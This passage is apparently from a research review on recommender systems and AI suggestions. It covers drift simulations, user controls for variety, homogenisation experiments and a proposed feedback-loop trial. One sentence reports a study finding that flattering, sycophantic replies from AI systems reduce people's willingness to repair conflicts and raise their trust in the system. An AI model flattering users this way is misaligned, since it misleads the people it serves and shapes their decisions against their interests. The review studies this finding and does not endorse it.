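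On MovieLens, more randomness gave more films a better chance of being recommended than purely random selection would. Less randomness gave fewer films a high chance but increased the lift, so people's ratings made more difference. Matrix factorisation also gave people more control than a neighbourhood method, which scores a film using the person's ratings of similar films. With the neighbourhood method, rating the films next in line to be recommended hardly helped, because those films were too similar.

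Films with higher average ratings were also more likely to be recommended. With the neighbourhood method, the correlation was 0.95 normally and 0.94 when people did everything they could to bring up each film, so they could do almost nothing to remove this bias. With matrix factorisation, the same efforts lowered the correlation from 0.87 to 0.57.

Curmei and colleagues prove that making items reachable doesn't have to reduce accuracy. They add an extra number to each film so that all the films' vectors have the same length, and give every user a zero in the matching place. Each extra number is multiplied by zero, so no prediction changes. In the example, the action film and the comedy get an extra 0, the action comedy gets 1.65 and the documentary gets 2. If Maya's later ratings raise her extra number from 0 to 1, and her other two numbers are both 1, the action comedy scores 3.25 and the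 others each score 2.

The proof assumes that she can rate enough films that are sufficiently different from each other, and that her ratings can be as high or low as needed. It also covers only the accuracy of the predictions before her ratings change. The extra number doesn't represent anything about her taste, so her new scores may not predict what she enjoys.

*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) found another possible drawback of randomness, which increased people's reachability but also made their recommendations more sensitive to changes in other users' histories. Matrix factorisation again gave people greater reachability than a more complex model, here a recurrent neural network.

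These audits all show what is possible for someone who knows exactly how the model works. Dean and colleagues warn that if real people wouldn't make the necessary changes, an audit could create "an appearance of fairness without substance". The audits also cover only a single round of recommendations. Curmei (2024), in *Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems*, argues that over many rounds, what is likely to happen matters more than what is possible, and that predicting it requires a model of how people behave. *Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (2026) proposes a practical alternative, in which software agents try to get a set of target items recommended within a fixed number of rounds.

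### Random picks and new items

Over many rounds, recommendations may also change what people want. Jiang and colleagues tested whether variety slows this drift, using the simulation in which a system shows five of 100 items at each step and each response changes the person's interest. They measured drift as the distance interests had moved from their starting point, divided by the number of steps.

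Random selection produced the slowest drift. Over 5,000 steps, it shows each item about 250 times, whereas a system that always picks the same five items shows each of them 5,000 times. But 250 showings can still change an interest. Drift was fastest with a system that had information on which items reinforced themselves most, followed by a perfect predictor, which always had accurate information on the person's current interests. Two standard algorithms that explore, Thompson sampling and UCB (upper confidence bound), fell between the perfect predictor and random selection. Thompson sampling draws each item's estimated appeal at random from a range of plausible values. UCB tries every new item before repeating any, then gives extra weight to items it has less data on.

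Jiang and colleagues also added random noise to the perfect predictor's scores. A little noise sped up the drift, as they had argued it might, but more noise slowed it again. Without noise, the predictor keeps showing the person's initial favourites, even if showing them increases the person's interest only slowly. With noise, it sometimes shows other items, and if interest in one of them grows quickly, that interest soon outweighs the noise. Even the smallest amount of noise in their published chart could shift a score by up to 5. This was large compared with initial interests, which were all between −1 and 1, but small compared with later ones, which could reach about 50 after 5,000 steps. Limited exploration can therefore help a platform find the content that most strongly reinforces a person's interest.

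A larger catalogue slowed drift with random selection, UCB and Thompson sampling, which took longer to get through it. But it sped up drift with the perfect predictor and with the system that had access to the reinforcement rates, probably because a larger catalogue was more likely to contain items that reinforced themselves strongly.

The most promising remedy was to keep adding items to the candidate pool. In the "slow" version, the number of added items grew with the square root of time, taking the pool from 100 items to 600 over 10,000 steps. In the "steady" version, five new items arrived at every step, and the pool reached 50,100.

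| Recommender | Slow growth | Steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | Drift stopped | Drift stopped |
| UCB | Drift nearly stopped | Drift stopped |
| Thompson sampling | Drift continued | Drift stopped |
| Perfect predictor | Drift continued | Drift continued |
| System that knew the reinforcement rates | Drift continued | Drift continued |

In theory, slow growth should not be enough for any of them. Suppose a designer wants to show each item at most 50 times. The system fills five places per step, so after 10,000 steps it needs at least 1,000 items, but the slow pool has only 600. After a million steps it needs 100,000, and the slow pool has 5,100. Whatever the limit, a pool that grows more slowly than in proportion to time will eventually be too small, and the system will have to repeat some item endlessly. The theorems about runaway interest apply when this happens.

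The simulations ended long before this became a problem. With random selection and slow growth, an original item appears about 130 times in 10,000 steps, compared with 500 times if the pool never grows. Each showing changes interest by at most 0.01, so interest in that item can move by only about 1.3. That is hard to distinguish from no drift on a chart where other systems produce changes many times as large. After a million steps, the item would have appeared about 1,800 times.

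Steady growth in the pool of items is necessary but not sufficient to rule out endless repetition. The perfect predictor stops showing new items once the person's interest in the items it shows most is higher than any new item's starting value. Even random selection would keep returning to each original item, though extremely rarely, about 6 times in the first 10,000 steps and 11 times in the first million. To be certain of preventing endless repetition, a system must also limit how often it shows each item, which steady growth makes possible.

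New items must also differ enough from old ones to keep choices open. Jiang and colleagues assume that interest in one item doesn't affect interest in another, and they note that an "item" can be a whole category. A video platform may receive thousands of new gossip clips a day. If Maya's interest in gossip in general is growing, a new clip reinforces it as much as an old one does, and the growing pool of clips doesn't protect her from narrowing.

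### Variety within a list, over time and between sources

One feed might offer Maya jazz, folk and rap every evening, while another offers only jazz one week and only folk the next, so that it is varied only over a month. A diversity score for a single list would be higher for the first feed, but she could still pick jazz every time, and her listening might narrow more than under the second. For this reason, Barlacchi and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate diversity over time. This advice is sensible even if one rejects their cumulative measure.

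Variety within a list can also affect where people end up when they click from one item to the next. *Improving Reachability and Navigability in Recommender Systems* (2015) treated recommendations as links between items and simulated people following them. With standard algorithms, they could not find their way around under realistic limits, but simple ways of diversifying the links helped. The paper uses "reachability" in an older sense, which concerns following links rather than changing the recommender's model of a person.

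People can also get variety by using several recommenders. The social network Bluesky lets users choose among feeds built by outsiders. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes one such feed for academic papers. Someone who uses several feeds keeps some choice even if each is narrow, because they can leave one that has become too narrow. This works only if the feeds use different data or have different goals. Using a second music app adds little variety if both apps promote whatever is at the top of the charts.

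### When people can choose variety themselves

A platform could let people who want variety ask for it. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* tested this with 102 American voters. All of them could vote articles up or down, but only half could also see which interests the system had inferred and adjust sliders for 11 topics and for the political stance of articles on each topic.

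Among people who initially received extreme articles, those with sliders were more likely to move towards less extreme ones. Among those who started with less extreme articles, people with sliders were somewhat more likely to move towards extreme ones. In both groups, recommendations became less politically varied, even though the sliders made people more aware of how little variety they were getting. So at least some people knowingly narrowed their news, which weakens the assumption that people would choose variety if they could see the problem.

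Slokom and Bellogin (2026), in *Beyond Centralization*, gave 22 people a film recommender for 53 days and let them switch between a personalised list and one that reserved 60% of its places for a variety of genres. Participants clicked on 65.4% of the personalised recommendations and 62.1% of the more varied ones. Slokom and Bellogin conclude that people prefer personalisation and that variety works best when it is optional.

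The evidence for a preference is weak. With 1,867 recommendations, a gap of 3.3 percentage points could easily be due to chance. People also chose when to use each list, so their mood may have affected both which list they chose and how often they clicked. And clicks are a poor guide to what people would endorse on reflection. The result is more useful as a rough indication that giving more than half the list to other genres loses few clicks.

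The value of variety may also depend on how much data the system has about a person. In *Exploration on Demand* (2025), language models compared lists with and without exploration. For users with only 10 items in their history, they more often chose the lists without it, by a small margin for lists of five and a larger one for lists of ten. For users with 50 items, they chose the lists with exploration in 73% of cases for lists of five and 61% for lists of ten. A longer history can help a system pick unfamiliar items that might suit the user. Real users may not agree with the language models' choices, however.

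A more basic limitation of sliders and switches is that people must know what to ask for. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) describes controls as "useless if you do not know which knob to turn". Maya may feel that her feed has become stale but be unable to name a genre that would help. She may also find it hard to tell whether changing a setting had any effect, a problem that *PILOT* (2025) identifies in social media feeds. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) tried controls that let people add randomness or loosen personalisation, which requires less knowledge of what is missing. It recommends putting such controls in the feed itself, where people will come across them.

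Newer systems let people edit a written description of their tastes. *SteerEval* (2026) lists reasons someone might do this, including correcting mistakes, getting out of a filter bubble and pursuing long-term goals. Maya could write that she wants to learn to enjoy opera, which the system could not have inferred from her clicks.

### The case for and against imposing variety

Leaving variety to the individual doesn't fully work, even with better controls, because people can't ask for things they have never heard of, and someone whose tastes have adapted to a narrow feed may see no reason to ask. The system also can't learn about tastes it never tests. Including some unfamiliar items by default gives people a chance to discover whether they like them and gives the system data on those tastes. Unlike a hard limit on how far a person's values can change, it also leaves people free to develop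 new tastes.

The most obvious drawback of variety is that some recommendations will suit the person less well. Some of the variety in Chang and Ugander's model came from the recommender's mistakes, which would raise a diversity score but give people films they didn't want.

Unfamiliar content can also be unwelcome or harmful. Someone who avoids war footage or diet videos for good reasons should not have to see them for the sake of balance. In a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, showing partisan users opposing political views pushed them further towards their own side. An earlier experiment by Munson and Resnick, which the news study summarises, found that some readers were more satisfied when most of the articles agreed with them, while others were not.

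One objection to varying people's feeds is that it is paternalistic, because the platform decides what is good for them. Maya may have settled on jazz after listening to everything from opera to metal, in which case a platform that keeps offering her rap is treating a considered preference as a fault to correct. The platform must also decide which differences matter, since a feed could be varied in genre and still contain only American artists.

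Defenders of imposed variety can reply that every list reflects someone's decision, so a feed ranked by predicted clicks is no more neutral than one that reserves a tenth of its places for unfamiliar music. This is a good argument for changing the default, because most people never asked for a feed ranked by clicks, but a much weaker one for overriding people who have said what they want.

A reasonable compromise is to include some variety by default, let people turn it off, and make sure they can still reach everything else if they change their minds. If Maya turns down rap, the app can stop suggesting it. But if she searches for a rap album a year later and enjoys it, that should be enough to bring more rap into her recommendations. This would keep the choice open without requiring her to listen to anything she doesn't want, though it would only work if she thought to search for rap.

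## Experiments in which people receive AI suggestions

Experiments can measure how people respond to repeated suggestions, which the models so far had to assume. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) came closest to testing a full feedback loop. The researchers trained an AI system on people's slightly biased judgements and showed its answers to new people, who became more biased than the original group.

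### A small bias that passes through an AI system

In Glickman and Sharot's main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these 5,000 answers answered "more sad" for 65% of 300 new sets.

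The network amplified the bias because people's answers were noisy. Suppose the answers have nothing to do with the faces, and 53% of them are "more sad". A system that always predicts "more sad" will be right 53% of the time, and no other strategy can do better. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random answers with this lean, it classified every set as "more sad". When they trained it on correct answers with the same lean, the bias stayed at 3 percentage points. A recommender that learns from noisy clicks could similarly turn a slight lead in popularity into a large one.

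Next, 50 new people judged 150 sets alone and showed no overall bias. They then judged 300 more in six blocks. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. By the last block, their first answers were "more sad" 61% of the time. They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying its answers.

For comparison, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with people who had seen the original group's answers and then judged new sets. These people answered "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more often than the original group. Two other groups received answers with a false label.

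| Source of the answers | What participants believed | First answers "more sad", last block | Changed answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 61.4% | 33% |
| AI | Another person | 55.3% | 17% |
| People | AI | 54.6% | 32% |
| People | Another person | 51.5% (average of all blocks) | 11% |

Participants who thought they were dealing with an AI system were two to three times as likely to change their answers after a disagreement. But the human partners passed on a much weaker bias than the network did, so the comparison doesn't show that people would resist an equally strong bias from someone they knew to be human.

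The same kind of learning can help people. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right. An accurate algorithm reduced the size of people's errors from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised people's average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points over 30 trials. Relative to participants' starting points, the two algorithms had equally strong effects, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

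Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for portraits of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants were asked to pick the most likely financial manager from six faces. They chose the white man 38% of the time after seeing these portraits, up from 32% before. A group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

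In these experiments, an AI system learns from one group of people and then influences a second group, but it never retrains on the second group's answers, so it is unclear whether the bias would keep growing. It might not, because the first group's bias shrank with practice, from 57% "more sad" answers in the first block to 52% afterwards. Glickman and Sharot also leave open whether the learned bias lasts. The results are only indirect evidence about tastes, because the face and dot tasks have correct answers, whereas a preference for jazz is not an error.

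### Agents that choose for people

An AI agent can make choices for people instead of only recommending options. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, tested whether such agents make people's choices more like everyone else's, less varied, or both. They measured distinctiveness by how unpopular the chosen items were, and variety mainly by how evenly the choices were spread across topics.

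The first study used old data from 1,000 American Facebook users. For each user, GPT-4o made about 42 choices, each between two pages the user already followed. A generic agent received no information about the user, while a personalised agent received the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. Compared with picking a page from each pair at random, the generic agent reduced distinctiveness by 0.21 standard deviations and the personalised agent by 0.08. The personalised agent reduced variety more, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21 for the generic agent.

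However, random picks don't represent human choice well. Someone who likes music more than sport would also choose more music pages than random picking would, so some of the lost variety may come from having any consistent taste.

In their second study, Matz and colleagues compared AI agents' choices with people's. They asked 348 people to choose 10 to 15 items from each of three catalogues, which contained 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. Agents based on GPT-5-mini then chose the same number, either all at once or one at a time. People's own choices were less varied than random ones. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the agents' choices differed from people's.

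| What the agent knew | Variety, all at once | Variety, one at a time | Distinctiveness, all at once | Distinctiveness, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | +0.29 | −0.80 | −2.20 | −2.44 |
| A summary of the person's ChatGPT history | −0.02 | −0.16 | +0.74 | +0.57 |
| The person's own choices from the catalogue | −0.04 | −1.58 | −0.20 | +0.49 |
| Both | −0.02 | −0.83 | +0.69 | +0.71 |

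When the generic agent chose everything at once, it picked items that were much more popular than the ones people picked, but from a wider range of topics. If everyone used it, their choices would become more alike without becoming narrower. When given a summary of the person's ChatGPT history, the agent picked less popular items than the person had, from a similar range of topics. Its choices were slightly less varied than the person's (by 0.18) on a second measure, based on the items' descriptions.

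Every agent's choices were less varied when it picked one item at a time. The loss was greatest for the agent that was given only the person's own choices from the catalogue. After each step, the researchers added its latest pick to the list of things the person had supposedly chosen, so it increasingly treated its own picks as evidence of the person's taste, and no person was there to reject them. This feedback loop can't fully explain the loss of variety, because the generic agent had no such list and its choices also became less varied. That agent had no access to its earlier picks, so it couldn't balance new picks against them.

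Matz and colleagues conclude that picking one item at a time also makes the loss of distinctiveness worse. Their figures support this for the generic agent and the agent that had only the ChatGPT summary. But the agent that knew only the person's catalogue choices picked more distinctive items when it picked one at a time than when it picked all at once.

The study also varied the order of items in the catalogues. Participants saw them in random order, in an order that a language model predicted would appeal to most people, or in an order tailored to them. The order made no significant difference to the variety of people's choices and very little to their distinctiveness. The simulation by Chaney and colleagues, by contrast, relies on position having a strong effect. Matz and colleagues' participants had to choose at least ten items and could browse the whole catalogue, so they had much more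 reason to look beyond the top than someone who wants one video on a phone.

The study can show how an agent's choices differ from a person's. But because no participant experienced the results of an agent's choices, it can't show whether the person would come to like those choices or ask for something else.

### Writing with suggestions

An earlier experiment found that people's work can become more alike even when they decide how to use the suggestions. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people in Britain each wrote an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Those by writers who could request up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than those by people who worked alone, and 9.0% higher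 for usefulness, which included whether a publisher might develop the story.

Doshi and Hauser also measured each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.9 points with one AI idea and by 0.7 with up to five. The increases are small, but the scores of stories by people working alone spanned only 8.1 points. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using the ideas but readers get less variety if everyone does.

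Later work mostly supports this finding. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, which Doshi and Hauser co-wrote in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports the same pattern in caption contests and collaborative storytelling. A 2026 study by Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer, covered in PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, found similar evidence outside the laboratory.

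Suggestions can also pull one group's writing towards another's. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each wrote at least 50 words on their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 65 received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. Without suggestions, Indian and American texts on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.48, where 1 means identical. With suggestions, the average was 0.54, a rise of 0.44 standard deviations.

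Some of this was stylistic. For the leave emails, which gave writers no reason to mention food or festivals, a statistical model correctly identified the writer's country 83% of the time without suggestions but only 60% with them. Content changed too. Indian participants who wrote about the festival of Diwali without suggestions often described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, whereas those with suggestions tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

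Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha tested which country's writing moved towards the other's by comparing texts written with suggestions in one country with unaided texts from the other. Suggestions brought Indian writing closer to unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing closer to unaided Indian writing by 0.12. A larger shift in Indian writing is plausible, since the model's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. But both effects are small, and so is the difference between them. The significance tests also treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although they come from only 118 people, so the results look more certain than they are.

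How much the AI system contributes also matters. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write one 1,000-word story alone and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on a different day. They randomly assigned the students to three ways of sharing the work. The table shows each story's average similarity to the others written in the same way.

| Who did the work | Similarity of text | Similarity of genre |
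|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 0.647 | 0.532 |
| Student planned, AI drafted and edited | 0.710 | 0.533 |
| Student and AI shared every stage | 0.743 | 0.527 |
| AI did everything, student approved or rejected | 0.779 | 0.592 |

Texts were more alike in all three arrangements with AI, but genres were more alike only when the AI system also came up with the ideas. In that arrangement, the average story mixed 4.1 genres, compared with 3.5 when students worked alone. Each story drew on more genres while the stories as a group became more alike, as in the diversity paradox.

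Everyone wrote alone first, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the difference between the two days. The comparison among the three arrangements is more reliable. It suggests that people who decide what to write about can use AI to draft the text without choosing the same kinds of story as everyone else, though their texts will still be more alike. The study used ChatGPT 3.5, which was already very old when the study appeared, and a newer model might produce a different result.

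### What remains when the suggestions stop

Suppose an app plans Maya's dinners for a month, and she ends up cooking much the same meals as its other users. She may just be following the plan, in which case only what she cooks has changed. She may have come to prefer those meals. Or she may have got out of the habit of planning dinner and find it hard to start again. Taking the app away would help distinguish these possibilities, but few experiments include such a test.

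In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) asked 61 students to list unusual uses for an everyday object and devise new features for a product each day for a week. Everyone worked without ChatGPT on the first and last days, and 31 of them used it on the five days between. About a month later, everyone did one more task, listing uses for a sponge.

ChatGPT helped students a great deal while it was available. On the sixth day, students with ChatGPT scored 39.8 for the novelty of the uses they proposed, against 14.8 for the others. After they lost access, the scores were 17.6 and 13.0, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Liu and colleagues conclude that creativity fell back to its normal level. They also report no difference a month later, although one of their tables shows that the former ChatGPT users scored significantly higher for novelty then.

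The similarity between participants' answers lasted longer. On the first day, average similarity was about the same in both groups (0.35 and 0.36). A month after the experiment, it was 0.39 among the former ChatGPT users and 0.33 among the others. The former users may have absorbed the kinds of ideas that ChatGPT tends to offer. They may also have picked up its phrasing, which would make their texts look more alike even if the ideas differed. Some may have used ChatGPT again, since the last task was part of a follow-up survey and not a laboratory session.

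In the one trial that tested people after AI help was withdrawn, their work remained more alike, but their creative performance was no worse than that of people who had never had help. The trial had so few students that it could have missed a modest loss of ability, and five days may be too short to cause one. *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis* (Gupta and Shabista, 2026) compares the possible loss to the effects of satellite navigation and proposes ways to test for it, but doesn't report a test.

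There is less evidence that preferences change. In the study of Indian and American writers, none of the 24 Indians without suggestions named sushi as their favourite food, while 3 of the 36 with suggestions did. The share who chose an Indian public figure was 54% without suggestions and 44% with them. Both differences could easily be chance, as Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha acknowledge. Someone may also accept the word "sushi" to finish a paid task sooner, without any change in what they like to eat.

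Other experiments have looked at what people intend to do. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that flattering replies from AI systems can make people less willing to repair a conflict and increase their trust in the system. Changing what someone intends to do about a conflict is closer to preference drift than changing the wording of their essay, although an intention can fade within a day.

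### A trial of the whole loop

None of the completed experiments retrains a system on the choices it has influenced and then shows people the retrained system's suggestions. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) identifies this as the main gap in research on homogenisation. It points out that companies can filter AI-generated text out of their training data, but this does not remove human choices that AI has influenced. The proposed chess experiment includes retraining but has no results yet.

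Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also distinguish between asking an AI for information and delegating to it, which means basing an important decision on its recommendation with little checking or thought. They suggest measuring how often people adopt a recommendation that conflicts with their earlier view, how long they spend looking at alternatives, and whether they can justify the decision in their own words. They predict that, in some areas, repeated exposure to confident advice will lead people to agree with the AI system more and search less on their own. If people searched as much as before, or more, that would count against the prediction.

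A trial of the full loop could use a film service and run for twelve weekly rounds. Each week, participants would choose films from a large catalogue and watch them. The researchers would randomly assign people to four conditions:

- **No suggestions.** People search the catalogue for themselves.
- **Random suggestions.** These ignore the person's tastes, which isolates the effect of exposure.
- **Fixed personalised suggestions.** A recommender estimates each person's tastes at the start and never updates.
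- **Retrained personalised suggestions.** The same recommender retrains every week on the choices people have just made.

The difference between the two personalised conditions would show the effect of the loop. Part of that difference could come from the retrained system learning people's existing tastes more accurately, so the researchers would need a measure of taste that doesn't depend on the suggestions. They could ask everyone to rate the same set of trailers before, during and after the trial, including trailers for films that the system never suggested.

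The retrained condition would need many separate communities, each with its own copy of the recommender. If a thousand people all trained one copy, an item that happened to become popular early could affect everyone, and the researchers would in effect have seen the loop run only once.

This makes the trial large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, a simple comparison needs about 390 people in each condition. But in the retrained condition, people in the same community influence each other through the recommender. If this produced a correlation of just 0.02 between members of a community of 50, the condition would need about twice as many people, which means 16 communities. The whole trial would then need about 2,000 people, even if nobody dropped out. Overlap between people's choices is a property of a whole community, so the retrained condition would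 still provide only 16 measurements of it.

After twelve weeks, the suggestions would stop. Everyone would choose from the full catalogue, shown in random order, once immediately and again a month later. The researchers could then remove each person's favourite genre and record how long that person took to find something else they enjoyed.

| After the suggestions stop | Most likely explanation |
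|---|---|
| Choices soon return to what they were | People had been taking what was convenient |
| Choices stay different, and so do ratings of the trailers | Preferences changed |
| Choices stay narrow, but ratings are as they were | Habit, or less ability to find alternatives |
| People struggle to replace a favourite genre | Less ability to choose |

Changed ratings would not show whether people were worse off. To help judge that, the researchers could ask participants at the start which new tastes they would welcome.

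## Experiments that compare clicks with considered preferences

To test whether clicks match considered preferences, some researchers ask people what they would ideally read or which posts they want to see. Others offer people a way to limit their own future use and see whether they accept.

Clicks and survey answers can differ without any conflict between impulse and reflection. Survey respondents may describe the reader they would like to be, answer without much thought, or ask only for the kinds of things their feed has led them to expect. A click can also be a considered choice. The conflict that Frankfurt and the two-process model describe is within one person, so the best evidence comes from people who report having both wants, or who act to restrain their own later behaviour.

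### Articles that people ideally want to read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built one recommender for what people actually want to read and another for what they ideally want to read. They showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. Participants said how likely they were to read each article now or save it for later, and rated how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read it. The researchers then trained models to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from a person's answers about the other 42.

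In the main experiment, 6,488 new people answered questions about the 42 articles. Each then received one recommendation from the remaining ten. Random assignment determined whether the recommendation was the top pick for actual preference, the top pick for ideal preference, or an article drawn at random. Participants could choose between the recommended article and a random one, but everyone read the recommended article.

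The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two recommenders picked different articles. Ratings are on a seven-point scale, and the last column converts the published test statistics into approximate standard deviations.

| Measure | Actual-preference pick | Ideal-preference pick | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% | −12 points |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.26 SD |
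| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 | +0.37 SD |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 | +0.20 SD |
| Would pay per month for the service | $1.84 | $2.19 | +0.10 SD |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 | +0.09 SD |

The ideal-preference recommender was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, and the other a paternity scandal. People enjoyed the ideal-preference recommendations less but felt better off for having read them. Each participant saw only one recommendation, so they can't have based these ratings on comparing a worthy article with a tempting one.

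Khambatta and colleagues looked at people in the first group for whom the two recommenders would have disagreed. On average, these people rated the ideal-preference pick 65 out of 100 for how much they ideally wanted to read it, but only 52 for how much they actually wanted to. This is fairly good evidence that people recognise a conflict in themselves between what they ideally want to read and what they actually want to read.

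The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers chose the ten articles partly because they produced large gaps between the two ratings, so an ordinary feed would probably show smaller gaps. Neither recommender learned from clicks, because even "actual" preference was a survey answer. The choice to read also differs from an ordinary click. Of the people who received an ideal pick, 60% chose a random article instead, which is not much like giving in to temptation.

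It is also unclear what the "better off" ratings measured. When participants answered a similar question before reading, the ideal pick already led by 0.69 points, compared with 0.71 after reading. They may have predicted the article's value accurately, or they may have judged the type of article both times, since finance tips are widely assumed to be good for people. A better test would check months later whether participants had saved any money.

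### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 806 American Twitter users rated posts from their own feeds in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. Everyone rated both sets, so the study didn't need to assign people to one feed or the other.

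Overall, people rated the engagement ranking's tweets slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. If the ranking mainly served impulses that people regret, they should have rated its picks lower. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed. The ranking's political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations.

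The result for political tweets fits the idea that anger attracts attention people would rather not give. However, the study compares two feeds and doesn't include participants' own clicks on the tweets they rated. The engagement ranking could also include tweets from accounts a person didn't follow, and people may like strangers' political opinions less for reasons unrelated to impulse. So the study shows that engagement ranking differs from stated preferences on political content, but doesn't establish that the same person was drawn to a tweet and regretted it.

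Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranks by stated preference. They kept the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 that person had rated. This feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisan content than the engagement feed.

The feed was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. A left-leaning reader, for example, would see fewer right-wing tweets attacking the left, but about as many left-wing tweets attacking the right. Showing people what they say they want could therefore narrow the range of political views they see. The feed also did not differ significantly from the engagement feed in how it made readers feel about either side.

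Milli and colleagues contrast this with research on Facebook in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. They suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, asking people to reflect won't necessarily broaden what they see.

The cost may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of those without hostility towards the other side, hostility fell a great deal and people didn't see more from their own side. The small pool of tweets also limits what the simulation can show. Half of them came from the engagement ranking, so the pool may have contained few civil posts from political opponents.

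### Likes, reposts and replies

Not all engagement is impulsive. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). They asked participants how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. They calculated how closely each person's ranking of the values matched the values in different sets of posts, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

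Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30), but the posts that X's algorithm promoted from those same accounts did not (−0.15). The table compares the algorithm's promotions with the kinds of posts people engaged with.

| Posts | Match with Democrats' values | Match with Republicans' values |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted by the algorithm | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
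| Reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People's likes and reposts matched their stated values, which suggests that many of these clicks were considered choices, but their replies did not. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which users reply to posts they object to and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this mechanism experimentally. The evidence on replies is also thin, since they made up only 6.8% (about 65) of the 961 likes, reposts and replies in the study.

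Even if the loop exists, users need not be acting on impulse. Someone who values tolerance may, after careful thought, reply to an intolerant post because of that value. The system would then be wrong to count the reply as a sign that the person wants more such posts.

### Limits that people set on themselves

The strongest evidence of a conflict comes from an experiment on what people do to control their own behaviour. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a randomised trial with two interventions. The trial took place in 2020 with roughly 2,000 American adults and covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, according to a later policy brief (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026).

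One intervention gave people a temporary incentive to use social media less. They continued to use it less after the incentive ended, which suggests that social media is habit-forming. The other intervention let people set limits on their own future screen time, which substantially reduced their use.

If Maya expected to watch as much as she thought best, she would have no reason to set a limit. By setting one, she shows that she expects to want to watch more at midnight than she now thinks she should. Unlike a survey answer, the limit may also stop her from watching when she wants to. Some participants may have set limits only because a study offered them, but surveys are at least as prone to that problem.

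Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or about 37 minutes a day for someone who spends two hours on it. The estimate depends on an economic model as well as on observed behaviour, and it can't identify which 37 minutes the person would give up. The trial suggests that people spend more time on social media than they would choose to on reflection. But it didn't vary what the apps recommended, so it doesn't show that ranking algorithms cause this gap or that people would reflectively choose different videos.

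Participants also paid little attention to habit formation and were only partly aware of their self-control problems. This is evidence against the assumption in Kleinberg and colleagues' model that people correctly predict what a visit will be worth before they open the app. The incentive's lasting effect also suggests that social media use involves the kind of habit that Agarwal and colleagues' method would wrongly count as considered value.

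### Feeds ranked by values or written instructions

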